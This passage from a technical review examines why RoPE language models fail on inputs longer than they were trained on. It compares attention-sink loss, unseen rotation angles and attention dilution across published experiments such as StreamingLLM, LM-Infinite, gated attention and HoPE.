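The post also passes on Jianlin Su's argument that distortion spreading from lower to higher layers can break a model even when training has covered all the rotation angles. The unrotated clusters in Llama 3 stayed intact on long inputs, which suggests that such spreading is not the main reason the sink is lost. Averages could still miss damage in a few important heads.

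### Does losing the sink cause the failure?

Wertheimer and colleagues also claim that a model fails on long inputs because its sink fails, which lets heads that should be inactive pass on unwanted information. Their evidence is that both failures happen at about the same length and that the mechanism is plausible. But the rotations that disrupt the sink also change the scores among all other distant tokens, so a head that searches for a fact could choose the wrong token even if the sink still worked.

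Existing repairs do not separate these effects. Hu and colleagues trained a model with RoPE and full attention on 8K tokens. At 16K, it retrieved none of the single facts planted in the text, but with YaRN it retrieved 99 percent. YaRN changes the rotation frequencies and sharpens the softmax, so it can correct the scores of ordinary tokens and restore the sink at the same time. Wertheimer and colleagues propose RoPE-ID, which also changes the rotation of all keys.

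Hu and colleagues also measured the entropy of attention, which is higher when attention is spread more widely, in a model that attends only to selected blocks of text. Between 8K and 16K, the entropy changed by 2.37 on average with RoPE and by only 0.10 when they removed the slow rotations from the same architecture. Attention with RoPE therefore changed suddenly beyond the training length, but entropy does not measure how much of the change involved the first token.

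*LM-Infinite* comes closest to restoring the sink alone. It tested the original LLaMA, which has a training length of 2K tokens, on scientific papers. When each token could attend only to the first few tokens of the input and the 2,048 most recent ones, the loss still rose steeply as soon as the text exceeded the training length. The loss stayed roughly stable when the model also treated the first few tokens as at most 2,048 tokens away.

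The two versions differ only in the rotation between the current token and the first few tokens. In both, the recent tokens were at distances seen in training. So a problem confined to the start of the input is enough to break the model, even when the first token is still available.

This result seems to conflict with the claim that the first key's short length protects it from rotation. The first token's score may have fallen in heads where its key's direction matters. Alternatively, the other early tokens the model kept may have reduced the first token's weight, because their keys have ordinary lengths and were also at unseen distances. As the table shows, ten such keys with a score of 0 would reduce that weight to 0.09. Keeping only the first token would show which explanation is right. Neither version of the experiment shows whether a repaired sink would be enough on a complete input,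 because both hide the middle of the text from the model.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would raise the first token's score in a failing model and change nothing else. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a suitable method, used there to weaken sinks in image generators. Adding log η to a sink's score multiplies its weight by η before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, and the other tokens keep the same proportions among themselves. Setting η above one would strengthen the sink. For language models, *BOS Summary* (2026) lists a similar tool, ZeroTuning, which rescales later tokens' attention to the first token separately for each head.

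The test could use Llama 3 8B on inputs of 16K and 32K tokens. The researchers would first run the model on only the start marker and the last 8,000 tokens, and record how much weight each head gives the marker at each query. They would then run the full input and adjust the marker's score to reproduce those weights. In the last row of the table, raising the weight from 0.0016 back to 0.95 would require adding about 9.4 to the score. Each query needs its own target because a head should shift weight away from the marker when it finds something relevant, and a fixed increase could prevent that.

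If the adjustment returned perplexity to normal, the loss of the sink would be the main cause of the general breakdown. If perplexity stayed high, the distorted scores among the other tokens would be enough to break the model. Retrieval would probably recover less than perplexity, since the adjustment leaves the proportions of attention among the other tokens unchanged, and a head that gives the most attention to the wrong token 20,000 places back would still do so.

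Moving only the first key to a distance seen in training would test whether its own rotation matters. Kiya and colleagues did this, but only on inputs of 64 tokens. If the account by Wertheimer and colleagues is right, the change should help little on a long input, because the other keys would still have raised scores.

The opposite experiment would lower the first token's attention weight to the level measured at 32K, but on an input of 4,000 tokens, where all the rotation angles occurred in training. If the model then failed as it does on long inputs, losing the sink would be enough to cause the failure. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these three tests for language models with RoPE. Researchers have tried a cruder version of the last test in several models by deleting the first token from the model's memory.

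## What happens when the first tokens are removed, or a model does not need them?

Some models fail when the first few tokens are deleted from memory, even if every remaining distance between tokens occurred in training. Keeping those tokens maintains normal perplexity over millions of tokens, but the model still cannot recall text that is no longer in memory. Some newer models depend less on the first token because a gate or an extra term in the softmax lets their attention heads stay inactive without attending to it. The published results for these models on very long inputs rely on frequency scaling, so they don't show whether rotation angles not seen in training would still cause a failure on their own.

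### Deleting the first tokens

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao, Tian and colleagues looked for a way to generate text indefinitely with a fixed amount of memory. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a key-value cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. When four line breaks replaced the original first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60.

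Their method, StreamingLLM, numbers tokens by their position in the cache. Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9. StreamingLLM numbers these eight tokens from 0 to 7. To do this, it stores the keys before rotation and rotates them at every step. Distances therefore stay short whether or not the cache holds the first tokens, so unseen angles cannot explain why the model fails only when those tokens are removed.

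A model does not need the original first tokens if it treats the latest tokens as a complete input and recomputes all their keys and values each time a new token arrives. This method is slower, but perplexity stays normal, and StreamingLLM nearly matches that perplexity. The oldest token in the recomputed input has nothing before it to attend to, so it can become a new sink. In an ordinary cache that has dropped the first tokens, the oldest remaining token's key and value were computed when it could still attend to earlier tokens. The cache therefore has no token with the unmixed hidden state from which the model normally builds a sink.

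Xiao and colleagues conclude from the test with line breaks that the position of the first tokens matters more than their meaning. Line breaks are a weak test of this, because they can also become sinks later in a text. But almost any token in Llama 2's vocabulary develops massive activations when it comes first, so ordinary words would probably have given the same result.

Deleting the first tokens does so much harm because the softmax redistributes their weight among the remaining tokens. If the first token had weight w, removing it divides every other weight by 1 − w. In a head that gave the first token 95 percent of its attention, the other weights grow twentyfold, and the head, which was almost inactive, now adds its output at full strength. In Llama 2 7B, the last token of a 4,096-token input often gave the first token more than half of its attention in every layer except the bottom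 two.

Removing the first tokens also damages question answering. Xiao and colleagues fed the chat version of Llama 2 70B a continuous stream of easy science questions. It answered 91 percent correctly when the cache kept the first four tokens along with recent ones, the same as when it was given each question separately. When the cache kept only recent tokens, it answered 0.12 percent correctly.

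### How much different models depend on the sink

Deleting the first tokens affects some models much more than others. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books while keeping different numbers of first tokens. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the others, matching their training lengths.

| Model | No first tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
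| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

MPT uses ALiBi, so deleting the sink can also break a model that doesn't use rotary embeddings. Pythia and Falcon use RoPE, yet their perplexity less than doubled when the sink was deleted. Losing the sink is enough to make Llama 2 collapse, but a similar collapse in Pythia or Falcon would need an additional cause.

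In Llama 2, keeping only the first token achieves 96 percent of the reduction in loss that comes from keeping the first four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the other three help because Llama 2's training sequences did not all begin with the same token. Its developers added start markers before cutting the text into sequences, so most sequences began with an arbitrary token.

They tested this idea by training three models with 160 million parameters each. An ordinary model had a perplexity of 27.87 without its first tokens, 18.49 when it kept one of them, and 18.05 when it kept two. A second model was trained with a special learned token at the start of every sequence. Its perplexity was 18.01 with only that token kept and 1,235 without it. A model trained with a consistent sink is therefore easier to run with a small cache, but it also depends more on that sink.

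The third model used a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

weight of key j = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(sₖ)),

where sⱼ is the key's attention score. This is equivalent to adding a key whose score and value are always zero. The model could have left unneeded weight on this key, but it still depended on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. By contrast, the learned key in the experiments by Gu and colleagues took over the sink completely. One possible reason is that a fixed score of zero does not suit every head. If a head's ordinary scores are well above zero, for example, the extra key gets almost no weight.

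### The mask, the cap and three proposed causes

*LM-Infinite*, which appeared a month before StreamingLLM, uses a similar method. As in the experiment on LLaMA described earlier, a mask hides all tokens except the first few and the most recent, and a cap limits distances between tokens to the training length. Because of the mask, the cap affects only the first tokens. On scientific papers of 4K tokens, twice the training length, the method reduced the original LLaMA's perplexity from about 10,000 to 4.5.

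The paper names three causes of failure on long inputs: some distances between tokens never occurred in training, each query has more tokens to attend to, and a cache of recent tokens lacks the first tokens, whose hidden states differ from those of all other tokens.

For the first cause, the paper offers a theorem according to which attention scores must grow without limit if a model keeps distinguishing new distances. Suppose distances up to n fall into α(n) groups, and the model's scores differ by at most a small amount ε, on average and after squaring, between distances in the same group. The largest score is then at least

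(α(n)/2)^(1/(2r)) × ε/(4e),

where r measures how flexibly the scores can vary with distance, and e is the base of the natural logarithm.

The theorem has little relevance to RoPE. Rotation does not change the lengths of queries and keys, so if those lengths are limited, the scores are too. Limited scores can separate only a limited number of groups, so α(n) stops growing. Even if it kept growing, the theorem's bound would rise very slowly. For a head with 128 coordinates, r is at most 256 by the paper's estimate, and at r = 256 doubling the bound would take about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many groups. The theorem therefore does not explain the measured rise in Llama 2's scores just past its training length.

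The evidence for the third cause comes from Llama 2's hidden states after the second layer. When the researchers projected these states onto two dimensions, roughly the first 25 tokens formed two tight groups far from the rest. They argue that without these tokens, a head's output cannot reach values that were normal in training. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' explanation, because deleting a token with a value near zero makes the head's output larger than usual.

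In a further test on papers of 16K tokens, keeping the first token lowered the average loss from 6.43 to 1.03, and keeping the first 100 lowered it only slightly further, to 1.02. The loss rose to 1.81 with the first 1,000 tokens and 4.96 with the first 2,000. The cap places most of those 2,000 tokens at the same distance, which hides their order, and each query also attends to more tokens than in training. Either change could explain the rise.

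When LLaMA could attend to the whole input with capped distances, its loss no longer jumped at the training length, but it still kept rising up to 8K tokens. The paper attributes this rise to the larger number of tokens, which is a separate explanation from unseen angles or a deleted sink.

### Why stable perplexity does not bring back the text

Both methods hide the middle of the input from the model. As with cropping, perplexity stays low, but the model can no longer use facts in the hidden part. Predictions stayed stable over four million tokens with StreamingLLM and over 200 million with *LM-Infinite*, but the model attended to only a few thousand tokens at each step.

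Xiao and colleagues measured the limit by asking a version of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned for inputs of 32K tokens, about facts at different distances from the question. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the model answered 75 percent of questions correctly when the fact was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, it answered 62 percent correctly at 2,300 tokens, but none at 4,600.

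In principle, the stored keys and values of recent tokens could still contain some information from older tokens, because the recent tokens attended to the older ones before the cache deleted them. The scores of zero show that the model could not use any such information to answer the questions.

A larger cache does not guarantee good recall either. With a cache of 16,384 tokens, the same model found only 29 percent of facts 13,800 tokens back. It also did slightly worse on facts 460 tokens back, finding 78 percent compared with 86 percent when it used the smallest cache.

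Keeping the first four tokens as a sink stabilises the model, but the instructions and facts that come just after them are still lost. On questions about stories, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 11.6 when the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 3,496. It scored 18.2 when the cache held 1,750 tokens from each end, close to the 18.7 it scored with an ordinary shortened input.

*LM-Infinite* can retrieve distant facts only by adding back some of the middle tokens it hides. In all but the lowest layers, each head can also attend to the five middle tokens with the highest attention scores, which are treated as if they were half a training length away. With this addition, the chat version of Llama 2 7B retrieved 81 percent of passkeys in inputs of 6K to 16K tokens, compared with none for the unmodified model and 44 percent for a model limited to the latest 4K tokens.

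The result shows that the model can still use a distant token if the token is treated as being at a distance seen in training. The choice of distance matters even within the training length. Treating the added tokens as 2,048 places away gave 81 percent on the tuning data, while treating them as 4,096 away gave 63 percent. This fits the evidence that models handle the longest training distances poorly because those distances are rare in the training data.

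### Models that can switch a head off

Some newer designs remove the need for a sink. A survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, groups them into gates, changes to the softmax and learned attention biases. The best evidence on long inputs comes from a gate that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added to each attention head. The head's output becomes

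(weighted average of the values) × σ(Wh),

where h is the current token's hidden state after normalisation, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. The multiplication applies separately to each coordinate. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates were mostly closed, with an average value of 0.12. A head can do without a sink only if it can close its gate almost completely. When Qiu and colleagues limited the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1 percent of attention.

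A model that gives little attention to the first token may still have sinks of some kind. Fesser and colleagues found that gates in image transformers removed the sinks that switch heads off, but increased the number of sinks that send the same vector to many tokens.

Qiu and colleagues then tested longer inputs. They raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to one million in models trained on 4K-token sequences, and trained them further on 32K-token sequences. They used YaRN to extend both the gated and the ordinary model to 128K. The RULER scores were as follows.

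| Input length | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary with YaRN | Gated with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 16K | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32K | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64K | not reported | not reported | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128K | not reported | not reported | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Without YaRN, the ordinary and gated models scored almost equally at 32K, so a working sink does little harm within the training length. With YaRN, the gated model scored far higher at 128K, but most of that difference was already present with YaRN at 32K, where every distance had occurred in training. From 32K to 128K, the ordinary model kept 83 percent of its score and the gated model kept 81 percent.

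The gate therefore seems to make a model more tolerant of YaRN's changes to attention, rather than of distances beyond the training length. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that an ordinary model relies on its sink to regulate attention, and that the sink cannot adapt when YaRN changes the frequencies without further training. They say they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect long inputs.

### A learned sink in the softmax

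OpenAI took another approach in its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias b in the denominator of the softmax:

weight of key j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sₖ)).

The bias has the same effect as an extra key with score b and a value of zero. The weights of the real tokens can now sum to less than one, so a head can give almost no weight to any of them. Unlike the fixed 1 that Xiao and colleagues tried, the bias can adapt to the usual scores of each head. It has no position, so rotation cannot change its score, and removing tokens from the cache does not remove it.

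The first token may still play a role. *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that gpt-oss keeps its attention sink on inputs that repeat one token, whereas Llama 2 loses it. The bias offers an explanation. If n identical tokens all have score s and value v, the head's output is

v × n exp(s) / (n exp(s) + exp(b)).

This grows with n, so the first token gets a smaller output than later ones even though all the tokens are the same. The bias therefore gives the model another way to identify the first position.

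OpenAI combined the learned bias with frequency scaling. Half of the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and YaRN extends the other half to 131,072 tokens. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis lists an original length of 4,096 tokens, a scaling factor of 32 and a base of 150,000. Each head has 64 coordinates, which form 32 rotation pairs, and 14 of these pairs do not complete a turn in 4,096 tokens. Without scaling, they would reach many new angles on longer inputs.

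This design suggests that OpenAI did not expect the learned bias to make frequency scaling unnecessary. The evidence is weak because the design alone does not show how the model would perform without frequency scaling. The main benchmarks on the model card cover reasoning, coding, tool use, health and languages, and do not compare retrieval with and without YaRN.

### The million-token study

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) sets out a plan for measuring sinks and recall in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a one-million-token context window. Its reported results come from models with about one million parameters, trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768, so it does not yet answer the question in its title.

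In these small models, the first token received 26.1 percent of attention with a gate and 31.6 percent without one. That difference means little, because the 31.6 percent is an average of three training runs that gave 8.9, 40.5 and 45.5 percent. The average gate value was 0.69, so the gates did not close during training as they did in the much larger model of Qiu and colleagues.

The recall results are just as inconclusive. At 768 tokens, the gated model answered 31.8 percent of questions correctly and the ordinary one 26.3 percent. Guessing at random among the values in the input would give 25 percent. Both models were also close to chance at the training length, with 28.1 and 32.0 percent, so the test could hardly have detected a collapse.

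The paper also claims that at 768 tokens the gated model favours recent facts more strongly than the ordinary model does, despite its weaker sink, but the paper's breakdown by quarter contradicts this. The gated model found 35.7 percent of the facts in the first quarter of the input and 35.9 percent of those in the last, while the ordinary model found 20.6 and 35.8 percent.

Training the ordinary model to predict only the final answer, rather than every token, reduced the first token's share of attention to 4.9 percent and hardly changed recall at the training length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that sinks in language models also largely disappeared when the training loss left out predictions with little preceding text. It concludes that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby tokens by reducing the influence of distant ones. A model can therefore lack a strong sink without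 any change to its architecture, which offers another way to study length failures.

### Would a model without a sink still fail at unseen angles?

A model with gated attention probably still fails beyond its training length, at least on retrieval. To retrieve a fact, a head must open its gate and give the fact a higher attention score than thousands of other tokens. Rotary angles not seen in training can lower that score or raise the others. The gate cannot correct this, because it scales the head's output only after the head has computed its attention weights.

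Perplexity might rise less beyond the training length in a model with gated attention. The gate depends on the current token's hidden state, not on the attention scores, so rotation cannot directly open a closed gate. Heads with nothing to contribute could therefore stay inactive even if their attention weights became disordered. However, errors in other heads could still open the gate if they changed the hidden state enough.

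A learned bias in the softmax offers less protection. Its score stays fixed, but rotation can still raise the scores of the tokens. If a few hundred of those scores rose to the level of the bias, the bias would lose almost all its weight, as the first token does in the earlier example. The head would then become active even though it still has a sink.

Researchers could test these predictions by running the gated models from Qiu and colleagues, which were trained at a length of 32K tokens, at 64K without YaRN. Qiu and colleagues' results at 64K all use YaRN, so they don't isolate the effect of unseen angles. Testing Kimi K3 would not settle the matter either, because it has no position encoding and therefore no rotation angles.

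If the gated model failed as badly as the ordinary one, losing the sink could not be necessary for the failure. Cluster overlap would also be less likely as a general cause, because Fu and colleagues did not find the two opposing groups of queries and keys in models with gates or learned sinks. If the gated model's perplexity stayed normal but its retrieval failed, the ordinary model's general breakdown would come mainly from heads that can no longer stay inactive, and the retrieval failure would come from distorted scores among ordinary tokens.

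## How much of the failure comes from having more tokens to attend to?

A longer input gives each query more keys to attend to, which can weaken attention even if every score stays in its usual range. Tang and colleagues list this effect, attention dilution, as a separate cause of failure from unseen angles. The clearest evidence of how much each contributes comes from Hu and colleagues, who removed one cause at a time in small models. Unseen angles stopped those models from retrieving anything at twice the training length. With the unseen angles removed, dilution became the cause of failure at about four times the training length.

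### A bound that does not involve position

Suppose that all of a head's scores for one query lie between −B and B. A key's weight is e to the power of its score, which is at most e^B, divided by a sum of n such terms, each of which is at least e^(−B). Therefore

weight ≤ e^B / (n · e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / n.

For any fixed B, the largest possible weight shrinks towards zero as the number of keys grows, regardless of the tokens' positions. The bound still holds after rotation, because rotation does not lengthen queries or keys.

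In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that such limits on the scores exist in every head of a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, so every softmax head must spread its attention on long enough inputs. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) derived a similar bound and called the effect attention fading.

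How soon the bound matters depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores, which replaces 2B. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of program code. It averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across heads. At that length, a head with the average spread can give any one token at most about 7 percent of its attention. For the head with the largest spread, the bound sets no limit until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens. So the theorem guarantees dilution eventually, but it cannot show that dilution matters at 16K tokens.

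Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head on a task that has no positions. Given a set of items, up to 16 in training, the model had to report a feature of the item with the highest value. Accuracy was 98.6 percent on 16 items, 97.1 percent on 32, 81.3 percent on 256, 53.8 percent on 1,024 and 12.4 percent on 16,384. This decline is much more gradual than in RoPE models, whose accuracy can fall to zero when the input doubles in length.

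Sharpening the softmax at test time raised accuracy on 1,024 items only slightly, from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. In a large set, the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score, and sharpening then moves more weight to it.

### What a longer input does to one relevant key

If one relevant key scores g points higher than all the others, and the others have equal scores, its weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−g)).

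With a score gap of 10, the relevant key gets a weight of 0.73 among 8,192 tokens but 0.14 among 131,072. The scores are the same in both cases, but the second has 16 times as many tokens. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) fitted a formula of this type to measured weights on a token one, two or three places back. The formula explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in the inverse of the weight.

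Multiplying all the scores by a number greater than one widens the gap between the relevant key's score and the others. This multiplier usually grows with the logarithm of the input length. For an input 16 times the training length, one common version is 1 + 0.1 ln 16, or about 1.28. It widens a gap of 10 to 12.77. The extra 2.77 is ln 16, so the ratio of the relevant key's weight to each other key's weight grows sixteenfold, and the relevant key's weight returns to 0.73.

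The multiplier adds 0.1 × g × ln 16 to a gap of g, and restoring the weight requires adding ln 16, so the repair is exact only if g is 10.

| Gap | Weight among 8,192 tokens | Among 131,072 | Among 131,072, scores multiplied by 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Real heads don't have a single gap between the highest score and all the others. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) therefore count the keys whose scores lie within t points of the highest one. The critical multiplier is the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t, where N(t) is that count. If the multiplier is far below this value, the softmax can't separate the best key from the next best, and if it is far above, one key takes nearly all the weight. In the example, the count jumps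 from 1 to n at t = 10, so the critical multiplier is ln n / 10, which is 0.90 for 8,192 tokens and 1.18 for 131,072. An ordinary softmax has a multiplier of 1, which is enough for the shorter input but not for the longer one.

Because N(t) differs between models, the best multiplier does too. Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen-7B-Chat had its lowest perplexity beyond its training length when the multiplier grew about as fast as the square of log n, or slightly faster. When they let a model with 124 million parameters learn its own multiplier for each position, those multipliers grew roughly as the square root of log n.

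Heads within one model also differ, so a uniform multiplier cannot suit them all. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a head that picks out one token needs strong sharpening on long inputs, whereas a head that averages over the whole text needs its attention to spread. The paper measures the effective number of tokens that heads in Llama 3 8B attend to. In a first-layer head, this number was in the hundreds and grew roughly in proportion to the input length, while in a head near the top of the model it stayed at one or two.

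Even so, a multiplier that grows with length can help retrieval considerably. Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, some with an ordinary softmax and some with scores multiplied by s · ln n, where each head learns its own s. The scaled models could still retrieve a planted number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, but the ordinary model could not. Nakanishi also raised the RoPE base of every model from 10,000 to 500,000 after training, which hurt the ordinary model even on short inputs. The scaled models may therefore have done better partly because they tolerated the new frequencies better.

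### More documents at the same angles

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3 to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a question. Position numbers restart at each document, no document text is longer than 300 tokens, and the question always begins at position 300. Adding documents therefore adds keys without adding new rotation angles.

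The model, trained on collections of 256 documents, still failed on much larger ones. When tested on web search questions, it chose the right document 95.8 percent of the time from 500 documents, 43.8 percent from 2,500, and only 0.2 percent from 10,000 (about a million tokens).

Gollapudi and colleagues then examined six heads in the layer where the model settles on its answer. When the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, the right document's share of attention in these heads fell from 82 to 0.18 percent, which reduced its odds by a factor of about 2,800. The increase in documents accounts for a factor of 20, which alone would have left the right document with about 19 percent of the attention. The remaining factor of 140 came from a fall in its scores relative to those of other documents.

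That fall is probably an indirect effect of dilution. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, so its keys barely depend on how many other documents there are. But the question's tokens attend to the whole collection. If their attention is diluted in the early layers, they take in more irrelevant content, and the queries computed from them in later layers match the right document less well. The layer's outputs for different questions also became more alike, with their median cosine rising from 0.47 at 500 documents to 0.90 at 10,000. A modest loss in each layer could thus add up to a collapse that the single-head formula would not predict.

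Some of the decline reflects a harder task, since a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. The accuracy of a conventional search model, which compares the question with each document separately, also fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. Two changes aimed at dilution kept the language model's accuracy from dropping to zero. Scaling its scores in proportion to the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17 percent. Limiting attention in the middle and later layers to the 256 highest-scoring documents raised it to 18.8 percent.

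A learned sink in the softmax, like the one in gpt-oss, achieved only 2.5 percent. Gollapudi and colleagues proved that such a sink is equivalent to multiplying the head's output by a gate. The gate can shrink the head's output, but it doesn't change how attention is divided among the documents.

### Removing one cause at a time

Hu and colleagues designed their experiments to separate dilution from the effects of position. They trained 345-million-parameter models on about 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 8K tokens, and tested them on three RULER tasks at lengths up to 512K. In the single-needle task, the model must find one planted fact. In the multi-key task, it must pick the right facts from among several similar ones, and in variable tracking it must follow a chain of assignments.

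One model used ordinary RoPE with full attention, and another used HoPE, which stops the slow rotations. Hu and colleagues rotated only the pairs with a period of at most 4,096 tokens, half the training length, so each of these pairs completed at least two turns in training. With 32 pairs per head and a base of 10,000, this stops the slowest nine. Longer inputs therefore give the HoPE model practically no unseen angles, but still give it more tokens to attend to.

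They also tested a repair for each model that required no retraining. For the RoPE model, they used dynamic YaRN, which adjusts the frequencies to the current input length. For the HoPE model, they used only log scaling, which multiplies the query at position p by 1 + 0.1 ln(p / 8,192) once p exceeds 8,192. The table gives the percentages correct on the single-needle, multi-key and variable-tracking tasks, in that order.

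| Input length | RoPE | RoPE with YaRN | HoPE | HoPE with log scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100 / 99 / 42 | 100 / 99 / 42 | 100 / 99 / 54 | same as HoPE |
| 16K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 93 / 21 | 99 / 92 / 17 | 100 / 98 / 19 |
| 32K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 92 / 84 / 6 | 75 / 4 / 5 | 100 / 97 / 18 |
| 64K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 74 / 58 / 3 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 83 / 21 |
| 128K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 44 / 39 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 48 / 6 |

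At 16K, the RoPE model fails completely, while the HoPE model retrieves facts almost as well as at 8K. Both attend to the same number of tokens, so that number cannot explain the difference. At 32K, the HoPE model falls to 4 percent on the multi-key task, but log scaling raises it to 97 percent. The scaling increases attention scores at that length by only about 14 percent and does not change the weights or frequencies.

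The YaRN result is a less clean test of unseen angles, because YaRN also sharpens attention. Hayase and Karakida point out that it multiplies both the query and the key by a factor, so the scores grow by the square of that factor. With the settings used here, standard YaRN would raise the scores by 14 percent at 16K and 30 percent at 32K. The HoPE model works at 16K without sharpening, so the corrected angles probably account for most of YaRN's benefit at that length. The sharpening must matter more at 32K, where HoPE alone scores 4 percent on the multi-key task and RoPE with YaRN scores 84 percent. Running YaRN without its sharpening, or the RoPE model with log scaling, would show how much the angles and the sharpening each contribute.

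Neither repair helps much with variable tracking. Even with log scaling, the HoPE model drops from 54 percent at 8K to 19 percent at 16K. The task takes several dependent steps, so small losses at each step could add up, but the experiments don't establish the reason.

The second collapse also occurred in two similar HoPE models trained earlier for *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Both scored 97 percent on the multi-key task at 16K, but at 32K they scored 11 and 19 percent. Perplexity worsened later than retrieval. The smaller model's perplexity was 4.95 at 8K and 6.42 at 32K, and exceeded 100 only at 128K, while the corresponding RoPE model's had already passed 100 at 32K.

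Dilution does not set in at a fixed length, because a model can learn wider gaps between scores if its training inputs require them. After further training on 256K-token sequences, the HoPE model found 96 percent of single needles at 128K, where the version trained at 8K had found none. The bound allows for this improvement, since keeping a key's weight constant on an input 16 times as long requires widening the score gap by only 2.77. The further-trained model still failed at 512K, where it found 2 percent.

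### What the entropy shows

Hu and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each query spreads its attention. The entropy is −Σ a ln a, summed over the query's attention weights a. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of tokens that would have the same entropy if they shared the attention equally. To isolate the effect of length, they kept the last 8K tokens of each text fixed and only added earlier text.

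In the HoPE model with full attention, the average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, equivalent to going from about 85 equally weighted tokens to about 1,180. That is a fourteenfold rise, whereas a head that always spread its attention evenly would show an eightfold rise, matching the growth in input length. Heads that had focused on a few tokens must therefore have lost some of that focus. Log scaling halved the average change in entropy from 8K to 64K, from 2.63 to 1.31.

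Entropy also helps to distinguish the two causes at 16K. When attention is spread evenly over all tokens, doubling the input raises its entropy by ln 2, or 0.69. The average change in the HoPE model was close to this, at 0.71. The change of 2.37 mentioned earlier, in a RoPE model that attends only to selected blocks, is more than three times as large. Having twice as many tokens cannot easily explain this, particularly in a model that does not attend to most of them.

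### Stable attention to the wrong blocks

That RoPE model uses HiLS, a form of sparse attention that *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* introduced. HiLS divides the input into blocks of 64 tokens, scores the blocks for each query, and attends only to the 32 highest-scoring blocks and the 512 most recent tokens. A query therefore attends to the same number of tokens at 16K as at 8K. Yet with RoPE, HiLS scored zero on all three tasks at 16K. In the single-needle task, at least one layer ranked the block with the fact first 97 percent of the time at 8K, but only 8 percent of the time at 16K. With HoPE, HiLS still found 99 percent of single needles at 512K. So unseen angles can ruin retrieval even when dilution is kept small.

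Limiting dilution is not enough either. Hu and colleagues also trained a HoPE model with Native Sparse Attention (NSA), which, like HiLS, selects a fixed number of blocks. Its entropy changed by 0.31 between 8K and 64K, close to the 0.20 change for HiLS. But its single-needle accuracy fell from 89 percent at 8K to 25 percent at 32K and zero at 512K.

NSA fails because it ranks the wrong blocks first. The block with the single needle came first in at least one ranking 29 percent of the time at 8K tokens and 10 percent at 64K. It was among the top eight 84 percent of the time at 8K and 34 percent at 64K. NSA's ranking was already poor within the training length, and this weakness did more harm on longer inputs. An 8K input has 128 blocks of 64 tokens and a 64K input has 1,024, but the right block must compete for the same number of places.

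Hu, Wei and colleagues attribute the poor ranking to such methods summarising each block by averaging its keys. The score of an average key is the average of the token scores, so a single strong match can be diluted by many weak ones. Suppose one block contains a token with a score of 10 and 63 tokens with a score of 0, while every token in another block of the same size scores 1. The averages are 0.16 and 1, so the second block ranks higher. In full attention, the first block would receive about 127 times as much weight as the second. HiLS instead learns a summary for each block by training it to improve next-token prediction.

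### Unseen angles first, dilution later

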